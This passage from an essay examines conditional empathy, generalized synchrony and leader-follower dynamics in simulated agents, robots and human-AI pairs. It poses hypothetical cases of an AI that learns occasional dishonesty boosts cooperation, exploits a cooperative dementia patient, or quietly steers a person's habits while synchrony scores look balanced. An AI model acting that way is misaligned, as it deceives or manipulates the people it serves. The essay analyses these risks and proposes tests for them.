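where each R is a payoff and B is the agent's belief that its partner is a reciprocator too. B starts at 0.5, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.33. It can rise to 1, for a λ of 0.5, or fall to zero.

The Reciprocator usually recognizes a selfish partner within a few interactions and stops helping it. In simulated evolution, it outcompeted fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat under most of the conditions that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested. Fixed strategies stopped sustaining cooperation once more than about 10% of moves went wrong by accident, while the Reciprocator still won at two to three times that rate because it treats a lapse by a trusted partner as a probable mistake. It also models what its partner believes about it, so it can distinguish a selfish partner from one that is withholding help because it has been let down. Making concern conditional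 can therefore keep an empathic agent from being exploited, at least among simulated players.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call their agent a "parochial cooperator" because it values only those it recognizes as its own type. This excludes selfish players and also altruists, who help everybody, including cheats. As the agent becomes sure that someone is an altruist and not a reciprocator, B falls toward zero and the agent stops valuing that person's welfare. This may be an advantage among competing strategies, but it would be a bad rule for an AI that looks after a very forgiving person.

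### If the partner is a human

An AI that set its λ based on a person's apparent λ would have to judge the person partly by how they treat the AI, which is a poor guide to how they treat people. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai et al., 2025) compared about 600 people in Japan with about 600 in the United States. In one game, a player whose partner had already cooperated could split the gains evenly or take everything. Among Americans, 75% shared with a human partner but only 34% with an AI. In Japan the figures were 66% and 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. Americans who took everything from an AI also reported far less guilt than Japanese players who did the same (0.7 versus 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6).

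An AI with conditional empathy would thus tend to conclude that its American users cared little about others, and would give their welfare less weight than its Japanese users' welfare. But most of those Americans would have shared with a person. They may have reasoned that losing a game does not harm a machine, and if that is true, the AI would be penalizing them for a choice that harmed no one.

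Unconditional kindness also has a drawback. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 people exchange messages and then play Prisoner's Dilemmas with other people or with agents built on language models. When people knew they were playing with a machine, they cooperated less with agents that always cooperated than with other people, but they cooperated about as often with "fair" agents, which balanced their own interests against the common interest, as with people. This suggests that an AI with visible limits may bring out better behaviour in people.

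The experiment is weaker evidence for making an agent's concern depend on its partner, because players met a new partner in every round and the agents had no history to respond to. The fair agents also sometimes broke promises to cooperate, and occasional broken promises were correlated with more human cooperation. An AI trained to maximize cooperation might learn from this that occasional dishonesty increases cooperation, although the correlation doesn't show that one caused the other.

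Withdrawing concern stops an AI from sacrificing itself, but it can also make the AI exploit people who cooperate. Suppose a home-care AI with λ = 0.6 lowers it to 0.1 after a patient with dementia has shouted at it for a week. If the patient then becomes cooperative, the advantage of cooperating back is 0.5 − 1 − 1, or −1.5 points, so the AI would take advantage of her on the days when she was easiest to care for. A patient who understood the rule would have a reason to always act pleasantly, whatever she felt, which would make her easier to predict and her distress harder to notice.

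Albarracin and colleagues sketch another version, which ties an agent's concern for its partner to prediction. When modelling the partner reliably improves the agent's forecasts, the precision of that model rises and the agent empathizes more. When the partner turns hostile, precision drops and the agent goes back to pursuing its own interests. But in their own test, the constant defector was hostile and still very easy to predict, with a Brier score of 0.001. Under this rule it would receive the agent's full concern, while a kind but erratic person would lose it. People would then have to be predictable for the AI to care about them. Albarracin and colleagues do say that adjusting precision would not by itself make an agent prosocial, and they suggest giving agents social needs that they can meet only if their partners do well.

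Another option is to limit what the AI may give away without changing its concern for the other person. Suppose an AI handles refunds for a shop and a customer keeps making false claims. The shop can cap her refunds or have an employee review them. The AI would still have a reason to warn her that a heater she bought is a fire hazard.

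## Two simulated birds that learn to predict each other

Pairs in the Prisoner's Dilemma matched only in their visible moves, but in generalized synchrony the systems' internal states are linked too, so anyone who knows the state of one can predict the state of the other. Karl Friston and the psychologist Christopher Frith demonstrated generalized synchrony with two simulated songbirds in *A Duet for one* (2015), then let the birds learn from each other in *Active inference, communication and hermeneutics* (2015). The birds earn no points and have no concern for each other. They only reduce their own prediction errors, so the simulations show what mutual prediction can produce by itself.

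Friston and Frith give both birds the same model of the song, and this model does not represent who is singing. A listening bird works out what state it would be in if it were producing the sounds it hears. This avoids the endless chain of models that mutual prediction seems to need, in which a bird modelling another bird that is modelling it needs a model of a model of itself, and so on.

### A song made by two chaotic systems

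Each bird's generative model has two levels. Both are Lorenz systems, named after the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who studied three equations as a simplified model of the atmosphere:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(r − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − bz

The Rayleigh number, r, determines the kind of motion. If r is below 1, all three variables decay to zero. If r is 28 and σ and b have Lorenz's original values, the motion is chaotic. It never repeats, and two copies that start in almost the same state soon move apart.

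In each simulated bird, two variables of a fast Lorenz system control the pitch and loudness of the song. A second system, about ten times slower, sets the fast system's Rayleigh number. The slow system thus roughly controls how the song develops, while the fast one produces its notes. As the Rayleigh number changes, the output can range from silence through regular warbling to irregular bursts of chirps. A parameter θ sets how strongly the slow system drives the fast one. The song is rich and chaotic at θ = 1 and loses this variety as θ falls to zero.

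Friston and Frith first played a song to a single bird and left out the last chirps. The bird's prediction error surged when the song stopped early. It also briefly perceived a chirp when the missing one was due, but at too low a pitch. Silence is therefore surprising to a bird whose model predicts song.

### Listening and singing by turns

The same model predicts both the sound of the song and the feel of the bird's vocal organ as it moves. To sing, the bird predicts that feeling, and its reflexes make the prediction come true. But a singing bird hears itself slightly late, and its model does not account for the delay. When Friston and Frith gave a bird high precision for both signals, it kept reacting to errors it could not remove, and its song became unrecognizable. Lowering the precision of its hearing restored the song.

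In the duets, the birds took turns, each singing for two seconds while the other listened. The table lists precisions converted from the logarithms that Friston and Frith report.

| Signal | Precision while listening | Precision while singing |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 7.39 | 0.14 |
| Feel of the vocal organ | 0.0003 | 1 |

A listening bird gives heavy weight to what it hears and barely activates its reflexes, so it stays quiet and revises its beliefs. A singing bird gives sound about one fifty-fifth of that weight and acts on its predictions. Friston and Frith fixed in advance when each bird would listen and sing. They acknowledge that a fuller model would include the birds' own beliefs about when to do each.

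### Apart and within earshot

The two birds began with identical models but random expectations about where they were in the song. When they were too far apart to hear each other, their expectations and songs diverged. When they were within earshot, they synchronized almost immediately. By the end of the first listening period, the listener's expectations nearly matched the singer's, and it took up the song where the other had stopped instead of just repeating what it had heard. Successive passages differed, with glides, warbles and chirps, but formed one continuing song.

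Laureano, Mendes and Ferreira (2024) explain in *Chaos synchronization* that chaos and synchrony seem to exclude each other, because even tiny differences grow, but that a strong enough connection can cancel this growth. For example, if the gap between two unconnected copies of a system doubles at every step, a gap of 0.001 grows to about 1 in ten steps. If each copy instead begins every step by mixing 70% of its own state with 30% of the other's, the mixing cuts the gap to 40% of its size and the doubling brings it back to 80%. After 20 steps, only about 1% of the gap remains. If each copy takes only 10% from the other, the gap grows by 60% per step. Synchrony in this example requires each copy to take more than 25%. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) reports thresholds of the same kind for two linked copies of a language model.

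### The synchronization manifold

We could plot the state of one bird on the horizontal axis of a graph and the corresponding state of the other on the vertical axis. For birds out of earshot, the points wander all over the graph. For birds within earshot, they settle on the diagonal, where the two values are equal. The synchronization manifold is the set of joint states that attracts a pair and then holds it. When that set is the diagonal, both systems are in the same state at the same time, a special case called identical synchrony. The birds reach it because their models are the same.

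Systems that differ can still reach generalized synchrony. Clocks in Delhi and Tokyo never show the same time, but either is enough to work out the other. (The clocks illustrate only the relation, since neither influences the other.) When one system drives another without being influenced in return, the relation is

u = F(x)

where x is the state of the first system, u is the state of the second and F is a rule that stays fixed over time. The birds influence each other, which calls for the broader definition that Moskalenko, Koronovskii and colleagues (2013) proposed in *Generalized synchronization in mutually coupled oscillators and complex networks*:

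F(x, u) = 0

This equation limits which states of the two systems can occur together, without treating either system as the driver. Moskalenko and colleagues tested the idea on two chaotic oscillators with slightly different natural frequencies. The oscillators reached generalized synchrony only when their coupling strength exceeded about 0.106.

These thresholds are a reason to doubt the broader claim in *A Duet for one* that synchrony is an "inevitable" property of two systems trying to predict each other. The claim rests on the general mathematics of the free-energy theory, and *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) finds that three of the six steps in one central argument for that theory fail. The simulated birds synchronize even if the general argument fails. But they listen with high precision and start from the same model, so they are weak evidence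 about pairs that pay little attention to each other or understand the world differently.

Synchrony makes a pair of birds less varied, but not necessarily either bird. If each bird could be at any of 1,000 equally likely points in the song, two unconnected birds would have a million possible combinations, an entropy of 13.82 nats. Two perfectly synchronized birds would have only 1,000 combinations, or 6.91 nats, but each bird would still range over all 1,000 points. Synchrony rules out only the combinations in which the birds are at different points, whereas the particle-tagging agent made its world predictable by stopping the movement. However, Laureano and colleagues note that linking chaotic systems can also turn their motion into a repeating cycle, which would make each system less varied.

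### Learning each other's song

To study learning, Friston and Frith gave the first bird a θ of 0.5 and left the second bird's at 1. Both birds had the same slow system, but they turned it into sound differently. Each bird treated its own θ as uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.125, and revised it after every exchange.

The two birds' θ values converged over 32 one-second exchanges. In the first exchange, the pair strayed well away from the synchronization manifold, but as the first bird's θ approached the second's, synchrony emerged and both birds sang fairly rich songs. The values changed in steps because each bird learned mainly while listening. While it sang, its hearing had low precision, so it learned little from its own song.

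Friston and Frith then repeated the experiment with the birds out of earshot. Each bird heard only silence when it listened, and the best explanation of silence is a Rayleigh number of zero. Both birds' songs became simpler and lower in pitch and had vanished by about the 16th exchange.

Friston and Frith conclude that the birds taught each other. Each forgot how to sing when it could not hear the other, even the second bird, which might look like the teacher because it began with the richer song. They also argue that the birds in a duet share their expectations, which they call "*our* expectations", because both birds produce the sounds and both explain them by the same hidden states.

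The comparison with silence only partly supports the first conclusion. It shows that the second bird needed to hear song to keep its own, but a recording might have worked just as well, and Friston and Frith did not test one. The loss of song also depends on a design choice, because a bird that learned from its own singing would have had some evidence against silence.

Friston and Frith say the simulations "simply illustrate" what can happen when two systems predict and learn from each other, and do not intend the birds as a serious model of human language or even of real songbirds. They needed several attempts to find a parameter that the birds could learn efficiently. They do claim a proof of principle for one narrower point, that learning to reduce prediction error can be enough to bring two different models into synchrony. One successful simulation is adequate evidence for that, but it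 does not show how often learning would succeed if the models differed in more than one number.

### Silence as a solution

A bird that predicts song but hears silence can reduce its surprise by singing or by learning to expect silence, but only singing preserves the song. In the short run, as Parr and colleagues explain, the bird will sing. In the first experiment, where the birds could not learn, the slow system kept running through each silent listening period and restarted the song at the next turn. When the birds could learn, they gradually came to expect silence.

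Birds within earshot kept their song because each had the other's song to explain. Their objective did not favour a rich song over a poor one. The prediction error from having different models disappears when the two values of θ match, and they could match at 1, at 0.5 or at zero. Two birds that both started at zero would each hear the silence they predicted, and no error would prompt either to sing. Whether a pair has a song in the end therefore depends on its history. People can end up the same way, like the resident who got used to a cold kitchen and stopped turning up the thermostat.

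A designer could try to rule out this outcome by measuring how much the two parties' predictions achieve, as well as how often the parties are surprised. The table uses invented figures for a song made of eight equally common chirps.

| Pair | Variety of the song (nats per chirp) | Listener's average surprise (nats) | Difference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sings, but the listener can only guess | 2.08 | 2.08 | 0 |
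| Sings in synchrony | 2.08 | 0.01 | 2.07 |
| Silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference measures how much the listener's understanding of the song helps it predict the next chirp. It is high only when the song is both varied and well predicted, so rewarding it would give the silent pair no credit. But it does not measure whether the exchange is worth having, and a couple whose long, inventive quarrels follow a familiar course would also score well.

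Curiosity might also help. The birds do not plan, so they never look for information by comparing possible actions. Parr and colleagues describe a later simulation in which agents use words instead of songs to play a version of twenty questions. The questioner asks because the answers reduce its uncertainty about a hidden scene. Such an agent has a reason to break a silence, at least until it has resolved that uncertainty.

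### What the birds lack

A listener can misunderstand sounds even when they are easy to predict. In *A broken duet*, Medrano and Sajid (2024) modified the Lorenz system so that it had two patterns of motion. These stood for two meanings of an ambiguous sound, as when an unfamiliar accent makes "ship" hard to tell from "sheep". A listener that was very confident in its predictions of the sound predicted it accurately but failed to settle on the speaker's meaning, while less confident listeners reached the right one. Friston and Frith's birds avoid this problem because their songs have no meaning.

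The birds also have no reason to mislead each other, because neither gains from the other's mistakes. Friston and Frith say they left deceit out of the model. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, a selfish player could exploit a partner that predicted its every move. Some researchers now propose synchrony as a basis for understanding between people and AI, but the simulation provides no evidence about what happens when one party would benefit from steering the other.

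The birds also have equal power. Each sings half the time and listens with the same precision, and neither can drown out the other or refuse to listen. Lundh points out that a disagreement between two people can end because one conforms to the other's beliefs or persuades the other to change. This distinction hardly matters between the birds, but it could matter a great deal when a person disagrees with an AI that talks to millions of people.

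The simulated birds have no welfare apart from prediction. Real songbirds sing to attract mates and defend territory, so losing their song would harm them. A simulated bird that stops singing loses nothing represented in its model, and it no longer has any errors to correct. *Dynamic Representational Synchrony through Collective Predictive Coding* (2026) describes a pair with more at stake, a simulated parent and infant who act together to regulate the infant's bodily state. The parent knows how its care changes the infant's body but has to learn what the infant's signals mean. Their internal representations align quickly, before the models they are learning have converged. This model represents the infant's bodily state as a separate quantity, so a researcher can check whether the infant is doing well without relying on how closely the pair is synchronized.

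## Leaders and followers in synchronized pairs

The simulated songbirds listened to each other with equal precision, so neither could impose its song on the other. But a pair can also synchronize when one partner does nearly all the adapting. If that partner is a person and the other is an AI, a high synchrony score could be a sign that the AI is controlling the person.

Suppose a woman expects dinner at six o'clock and the AI that runs her kitchen plans to serve it at eight. Call six o'clock 0 and eight o'clock 1. Every day, her expected time and the AI's planned time each move towards the other by a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. In an equal pair, both fractions are 0.2. In an unequal pair, the woman's is 0.39 and the AI's is 0.01.

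| Day | Gap in both pairs | Equal pair: woman, AI | Unequal pair: woman, AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.39, 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.32, 0.68 | 0.62, 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.497, 0.503 | 0.969, 0.975 |

In both pairs, the gap shrinks each day to 0.6 of its size the day before, because the rate depends only on the sum of the two fractions. Any score based on the gap is therefore the same for both pairs. But the equal pair settles at 0.5, or seven o'clock, while the unequal pair settles at 0.975, or three minutes before eight. In the unequal pair, the AI has barely moved towards what the woman originally expected and has changed her expectation almost completely.

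### Synchrony without feedback

Physicists first defined generalized synchrony for pairs in which only one system influences the other. Laureano and colleagues credit Rulkov and colleagues with introducing the term in 1995, in *Generalized synchronization of chaos in directionally coupled chaotic systems*. Rulkov and colleagues limited their study to a driving system that sends a signal to a responding system without getting feedback, because this made the problem easier to analyse.

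A radio-controlled clock is an everyday example. It sets itself by a signal from a distant transmitter, which would broadcast the same time even if the clock were broken. The two stay closely synchronized, but the influence runs only from the transmitter to the clock.

The broader definition from Moskalenko and colleagues covers pairs with any degree of asymmetry, so evidence that a person and an AI are in generalized synchrony would not show which of them was driving. An assistant that followed someone's habits perfectly without affecting them would fit the 1995 definition just as well as an AI that dictated those habits.

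### Two robots with different habits

In *Leading or Following?*, Wirkuttis and Tani (2021) studied how a leader emerges when two simulated humanoid robots imitate each other. Both robots had learned to make arm movement A first, then either B or C. In Robot 1's training data, C followed A 80% of the time and B followed it 20%. Robot 2's data had the opposite proportions. The robots could therefore agree easily on A, but at least one had to depart from its habit for them to agree on the next movement.

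Each robot used a neural network that predicted both its own next movement and what it would see the other robot do. The network formed a belief in advance, called the prior, and revised it after watching its partner. The revised belief is the posterior. Free energy can be written in terms of these two beliefs, and the robots minimized a weighted version of it:

F = w D[q(x) ‖ p(x)] − E[ln p(y | x)]

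Here p(x) is the prior, q(x) is the posterior and y is what the robot observes. The first term is complexity, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. The second is accuracy, which measures how well the posterior explains the observation. When w is 1, this is the ordinary free energy. A larger w penalizes the robot more for moving away from its prior.

Wirkuttis and Tani compared a weight of 3.4, which they call looser regulation of complexity, with a weight of 0.005, which they call tighter. The names are confusing because the "looser" robot is penalized more for departing from its prior. Suppose, as a simplified case, that a robot predicts a value of 0, sees a value of 1 and gives its prediction and its senses equal precision. Its revised belief is 1 / (1 + w), where w is the weight. This is 0.23 for the looser robot and 0.995 for the tighter one.

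The weight also affected what the robots learned in training. The penalty pushed the looser robot's priors close to its posteriors, which left little room for randomness, so it learned repeatable plans. When Wirkuttis and Tani had each network generate movements alone from the same starting point, repeated runs stayed alike for about 139 time steps with the larger weight and about 43 with the smaller one. The looser robot tended to lead because it had a firmer plan and revised it less readily.

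To measure synchronization, Wirkuttis and Tani used a program that labelled each robot's movement at every time step. They left out A, on which the robots already agreed, and any movement the program could not classify. Whenever either robot was making B or C, they checked whether the other was making the same movement.

| Pair | Robot 1's share of B, alone → together | Robot 2's share of B, alone → together | Synchronization on B and C |
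|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 tighter, Robot 2 looser | 22% → 70% | 75% → 73% | 56% |
| Both looser | 24% → 17% | 75% → 61% | 31% |
| Both tighter | 22% → 52% | 44% → 20% | 42% |

Only the pair with one looser and one tighter robot synchronized significantly more than the chance rate, which Wirkuttis and Tani put at 32%. The looser robot led by keeping its habit, and the tighter one followed, largely giving up its own. In the network layer closest to movement, the follower's posterior differed from its prior by 109.1 on average, compared with 0.4 for the leader. Two looser robots mostly did not respond to each other. Two tighter robots each moved towards the other's habit, so their adjustments tended to cancel out.

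The 56% figure is weaker evidence of imitation than it seems. The 32% chance rate is calculated as if the robots kept the habits in their training data. With the shares of B and C from the actual interaction, the same formula gives 59%, so robots moving independently at those rates would have matched about as often. The follower's change from 22% to 70% B is much better evidence that the leader influenced it.

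### Synchrony with and without a leader

Wirkuttis and Tani concluded that imitation tends to succeed when one robot leads and the other follows. But the group's next study found that robots can also synchronize by taking turns, so designers who want an AI to synchronize with people may not have to accept that one side will dominate.

Wirkuttis, Ohata and Tani (2023), in *Turn-Taking Mechanisms in Imitative Interaction*, trained all their robots with the same weight and changed it only when the robots interacted. They tried 50 weights for each robot, from 0.001 to 5, in every combination. With five trained networks, this came to 12,500 simulated interactions.

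When both weights were large, the robots ignored each other. When one was large and the other small, the robot with the larger weight led. When both were small or moderate and roughly equal, the robots switched between B and C together, so each sometimes followed the other's habit.

The robots made the same movement more than 80% of the time on average as long as neither weight exceeded about 1.5. This score is easier to achieve than the 2021 one because it includes A. Weights in this range produced both pairs that took turns and pairs with a fixed leader, so high synchrony did not show which kind a pair was.

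In another test, Wirkuttis and colleagues made the two weights rise and fall in opposition, so that one robot became firmer as the other became more flexible. The robots then took turns leading on a regular schedule, much like Friston and Frith's birds.

The experimenters chose every weight in these studies. The simulations show that a difference in firmness is enough to make one robot lead, but they don't show what balance a person and an AI would reach if no one set the weights. The leading robot had no goal of dominating and, unlike the selfish players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, gained nothing at the follower's expense. An AI could come to lead people in the same way, because it revises its expectations less than they do.

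### When a confident listener misunderstands

A firm partner leads only if the other can adapt. In Medrano and Sajid's simulation of misheard speech, the speaker does not react to the listener, so only the listener can adjust.

Medrano and Sajid compare a native listener, whose prior beliefs about the language are very precise, with a non-native listener, whose beliefs are more flexible. In their example, "Yesterday I go to the store," a native listener who firmly expects "went" may be confused, while a listener with looser expectations accommodates the error. In the simulation, the confident listener's misunderstanding persisted because each possible meaning is a stable pattern, and a listener who settles into one tends to stay there.

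The confident listener still predicted the sounds well, so a measure based on sound alone would have missed the failure. An AI could similarly predict a person's words accurately but misunderstand what the person wanted. For example, it might correctly predict that a polite guest will accept more food and wrongly conclude that the guest is still hungry.

If the speaker could adapt too, they might resolve the misunderstanding by changing how they talk. People already do this when a voice assistant fails to recognize their accent and they repeat themselves in a more standard one. The assistant then recognizes their words only because they adjusted to its limits.

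### Feeling in control

Tani's group has studied the sense of agency, which is related to whether people would notice an AI leading them. Ohata and Tani (2020), in *Investigation of the Sense of Agency in Social Cognition*, define it as the match between an action's intended and actual results. After training a simulated robot, they changed the weight on complexity and concluded that this affected both the strength of the robot's sense of agency and how it interacted. The robot's partner was a recording, which could lead but not follow.

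*Controlling the Sense of Agency in Dyadic Robot Interaction* (2021), an earlier version of Wirkuttis and Tani's study of leaders and followers, uses the same idea. The leader moved as it had planned, while the follower often planned one movement and made another. By this definition, the leader had more agency. The definition concerns a match inside a model, so it does not imply that either robot felt anything.

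*Trust as Extended Control* states that people feel a sense of agency when the predicted results of a movement match what they sense. The paper also notes that outside cues can strengthen this feeling. A person can therefore feel in control without having much influence.

Learning makes this problem worse. The follower robot's network did not learn during the interaction, so its old habit kept conflicting with what it did. A person would gradually form new habits. In the dinner example, the woman in the unequal pair eventually plans to eat just before eight and does so. Her intention matches the result, so her sense of agency should be as strong as it was when she ate at six. Asking her whether she feels in control would work best in the first few days, while the gap between her intention and the result was still large.

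### Measuring who influences whom

Wirkuttis and colleagues distinguished leaders from followers by using transfer entropy, which measures how much one party's past helps predict the other's future. The transfer entropy from X to Y is

T = H(Y_next | Y_now) − H(Y_next | Y_now, X_now)

where H is the uncertainty that remains about Y's next move. It is zero if X's present move adds nothing to what Y's own present move already reveals.

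Suppose an AI recommends a comedy or a thriller at random each evening, and 90% of the time a man watches that kind of film the next evening. His previous choice does not help us predict his next one, which leaves 0.69 nats of uncertainty. Knowing the AI's recommendation lowers this to 0.33 nats, so the transfer entropy from the AI to the man is 0.37 nats after rounding. The transfer entropy from the man to the AI is zero because his choices do not affect the recommendations.

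Information flowed mainly from the robot with the larger weight to the one with the smaller weight. It flowed about equally in both directions when the robots took turns, and hardly at all when they ignored each other. When one robot's weight rose as the other's fell, the direction of flow switched whenever the lead changed.

However, this measure can fail when control is complete. If the AI always recommends thrillers and the man always watches them, there is no uncertainty left to reduce, so transfer entropy is zero in both directions. It would also be zero for two people who had always liked thrillers. Researchers therefore have to measure it while the pair is still adjusting or after something has disturbed the pair.

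It can also make good service look like leadership. Suppose an AI sees in a man's calendar that he plans to cook curry on Friday, and it orders the ingredients on Thursday. The order comes before the cooking and helps predict it, so the AI may appear to lead, even though the man's plan caused both.

A better test is to disturb each side separately. Suppose the woman and the AI in the dinner example have settled on a time, and a researcher shifts either her expectation or the AI's plan by an hour. The two then settle on a time again.

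| What the researcher shifts by 60 minutes | Change in the equal pair's dinner time | Change in the unequal pair's dinner time |
|---|---|---|
| The woman's expectation | 30 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| The AI's plan | 30 minutes | 58.5 minutes |

Researchers need to disturb both the AI and its human partner. If they disturbed only the person and the AI did not respond, the AI might be controlling her or merely ignoring her, as the two looser robots ignored each other. They would have evidence of control only if the person also moved when the AI did.

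*Synchronization of Chaos* (2017) describes a related test for one-way coupling. Researchers drive two copies of the responding system with the same signal but start them in different states. If the copies eventually behave identically, the driver determines what the responder does. Nobody can copy a person, but researchers could give the same AI to people who begin with different expectations. If one woman starts at six and another at seven, they end up 30 minutes apart with the AI from the equal pair and 1.5 minutes apart with the AI from the unequal pair. A real study would need many participants because people differ in how readily they adapt.

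Arguments and misunderstandings disturb a pair without an experimenter's intervention. *Geometric Hyperscanning under Active Inference* (Hinrichs, Albarracin et al., 2025) proposes tracking these ruptures through changes in the network of connections between two people's brain signals. Its model assumes that both people must make coordinated changes to repair a rupture. But the unequal pair closes its gap as fast as the equal one, with the woman doing 97.5% of the moving. The proposed measure gives one value for the whole network, so it might show when a rupture ended without showing who changed more.

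### Pushing a robot

Tani's group has run a physical version of the disturbance test. In *Human-Robot Kinaesthetic Interaction Based on Free Energy Principle*, Sawada, Ohata and Tani (2023) trained a humanoid robot on four repeating arm movements and the usual transitions between them. An experimenter then held both its arms and tried to make it switch movements while sensors measured the force required.

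The researchers tested weights on complexity of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and the experimenter needed more force when the weight was larger. Above 0.1, the robot resisted so strongly that the experimenter had trouble starting a change and, in preliminary trials, "just followed" it. The same design could therefore follow a person or lead one, depending on this one weight, which the person could not see.

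The robot was also harder to move through transitions it had not learned. Even at the lowest weight, these took more force, and only 24 of 30 attempts succeeded. An AI might similarly yield to familiar requests but resist unusual ones, so a fair test of its responsiveness should include requests its designers did not anticipate.

These results are good evidence about the robot but weak evidence about people. The experimenter followed a fixed plan of which changes to attempt, and Sawada and colleagues did not analyse the human side. They say that future studies should use ordinary participants.

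*Shall We Dance?* (Hashimoto, Tani and Kasahara, 2026) describes a newer robot that adapts more readily, an arm that dances hand in hand with a person. When the person changes the pattern, the robot's prediction error rises, and the robot revises its belief until it settles into the new pattern. It can do this at any moment, without having learned when changes usually occur. It also infers the person's tempo and speeds up or slows down to match.

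In the trial, a person repeatedly pushed the robot from one pattern to another, and the robot adapted each time. This is a clear example of meeting expectations, since the robot changed to suit the person. But the trial used only two patterns, and Hashimoto and colleagues report sample recordings instead of statistics from many dancers.

They also write that resistance at the hands disappears once the robot has inferred the dancer's new intention, and they treat this lightness as confirmation that it has. However, the resistance would also disappear if the dancer gave up and followed the robot. She could tell the difference by remembering which pattern she had wanted, but this would be harder if her preference had changed along the way.

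### When following is harmless

One-sided adaptation is often benign. When a child learns that seven times eight is 56, only the child adapts, and it would be absurd for the teacher to compromise on the answer. The dinner example looks troubling partly because dinner time is a matter of taste, so the AI has no special claim to be right.

Teachers and controllers hold firm for different reasons. A good teacher's answer depends on the evidence, so a pupil who finds a mistake in the textbook can change the teacher's mind, whereas a controlling AI would keep its answer whatever the pupil found. Researchers can test for this difference by changing the facts as well as the parties' expectations. For instance, a driver may follow a navigation system at every turn, but the system should choose a new route if a road closes. If it keeps sending her towards the closed road, it is holding firm in a way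 that no longer helps her.

Teachers also adapt how they teach. *A World unto Itself* (Vasil, Badcock and colleagues, 2019) reviews evidence that speakers fit their words to what they think a listener needs. If the listener doesn't know Turkish folklore, a speaker might describe a terrifying creature that appears during sleep paralysis instead of using its name, Karabasan. The listener's beliefs change more than the speaker's, but the speaker has to respond to the listener to change them.

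An AI that responds to a person in this way may still be controlling them, because a skilled manipulator also adjusts the message to the audience. To avoid being controlled, the person needs to be able to influence the AI's aims as well as its wording. For example, a piano teacher may choose the fingering while the pupil chooses the music. If the teacher also chose every piece and ignored the pupil's objections, the lessons would be much closer to control, however patiently the teacher explained each choice.

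A single average of influence could hide who leads on the decisions that matter most. Suppose an AI yields to a woman on the colour of her calendar and the volume of her alarm, but she yields to it on which friends to see and whether to change jobs. If the test counts each topic once, their influence looks balanced. The test should therefore measure influence separately for each kind of decision, and the person should have a say in which kinds matter.

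What people can do once the AI is gone also matters. Teaching usually leaves people able to do more on their own, including things the teacher did not predict. One-sided lessons have widened a language student's options if she can hold a conversation without her tutor, but have mainly made her easier to predict if she can only repeat phrases the tutor expects. Some harmless services teach no new skill. A guide may lead tourists through an unfamiliar city, for example, but the tourists chose the destination and can leave the tour.

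People may also be willing followers. Vasil and colleagues propose that humans evolved to expect other people's minds to resemble their own, and that they communicate partly to gather evidence of this resemblance. If so, people might readily adapt to an AI and take the resulting agreement as a sign that it understands them. The proposal concerns communication between humans, and Vasil and colleagues do not test it on machines. They also cite a study in which infants were dissatisfied when adults ignored their attempts to share attention, which suggests that people want a response as well as agreement.

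Short studies are likely to miss slow changes in who adapts. *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction* (Glaw, 2026) reviews research on both topics and recommends studying them together over long periods in real settings. If a person moved 1% of the remaining distance each day towards an AI that never moved, a one-day test would probably detect nothing, but after a year the person would have moved 97% of the way.

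## Groups and networks that share their beliefs

AI systems in a network could send each other their beliefs directly, whereas robots, birds and dancers reveal their expectations only through what they do. Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2024) propose such a network of people, software, robots and sensors in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*. They call it "shared intelligence" and think it is the most likely route to superintelligence. All of them were affiliated with the AI company VERSES.

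### Six people and an elephant

Friston and colleagues explain the idea with a dark room that contains an elephant. A person alone in the room has to feel her way from the tail to the legs to the trunk before she can work out what is there. Six people spread around the room, calling out what they feel, can reach the answer sooner because they share the relevant parts of a generative model, along with words such as "trunk".

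In the proposed network, members would send each belief as a set of probabilities, so the receiver would know how confident the sender was. Each message would also include the belief's subject and source. Members would attend to the messages they expected to learn most from. As they exchanged beliefs, their models would become more alike, until each could predict the others. Friston and colleagues say that this generalized synchrony can be read as "mutual understanding" because it occurs in a shared space of beliefs.

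The strongest case for the proposal comes from simulations in *Federated inference and belief sharing* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2024). Three agents, like birds watching for predators, each see only part of their surroundings and broadcast what they believe, so each can use what the others see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each bird starts with even odds that a hawk is near, and its own view makes it 80% sure, or 4 to 1. If the three views are independent, the combined odds are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, and every bird can be 98% sure. In further simulations, a newcomer learned the group's language by listening, and three agents without a language developed one.

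The ecosystem proposal's roadmap allowed two years for AI that can take its users' perspective and eight years for shared intelligence. It called even a proof of principle for shared intelligence "aspirational". Researchers have since tested parts of the idea, mostly in small simulations, and one of the first tests found a serious fault in the simplest way of sharing beliefs.

### Echo chambers and self-doubt

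*Belief sharing* (Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2024), also from VERSES, simulates agents searching for a stationary object on a network of locations. Each agent has one belief about its own location and another about the object's, and it prefers to see the object. At the object's location, an agent sees it 80% of the time. At any other location, the agent has a false sighting 20% of the time. At each step, agents can also send each other their current beliefs about where the object is. The receiver treats these messages as observations, as in the simulations with three agents.

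In the first test, two agents began with a slight belief that the object was at location 11 or 13. Çatal and colleagues restricted the agents' movement so that they could not gather evidence about its real location. The agents still grew more confident in the two locations as they exchanged beliefs. Once this echo chamber had formed, they usually stayed in it unless they all changed their minds enough at the same time.

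An agent forms its new belief by combining its previous belief, its latest observation and its partner's message, which itself combines the partner's previous belief and latest observation. If both previous beliefs came from the same source, the agent counts that source twice. In the next exchange, the partner's belief also includes what the agent told it last time, so the agent counts its own opinion as if it were new evidence.

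For example, suppose two neighbours have read the same rumour that a bridge is closed, and each gives it a probability of 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1. They keep telling each other their current odds, and each multiplies their own odds by the other's, as if the other's were independent evidence.

| Exchanges so far | Each neighbour's odds that the bridge is closed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.60 |
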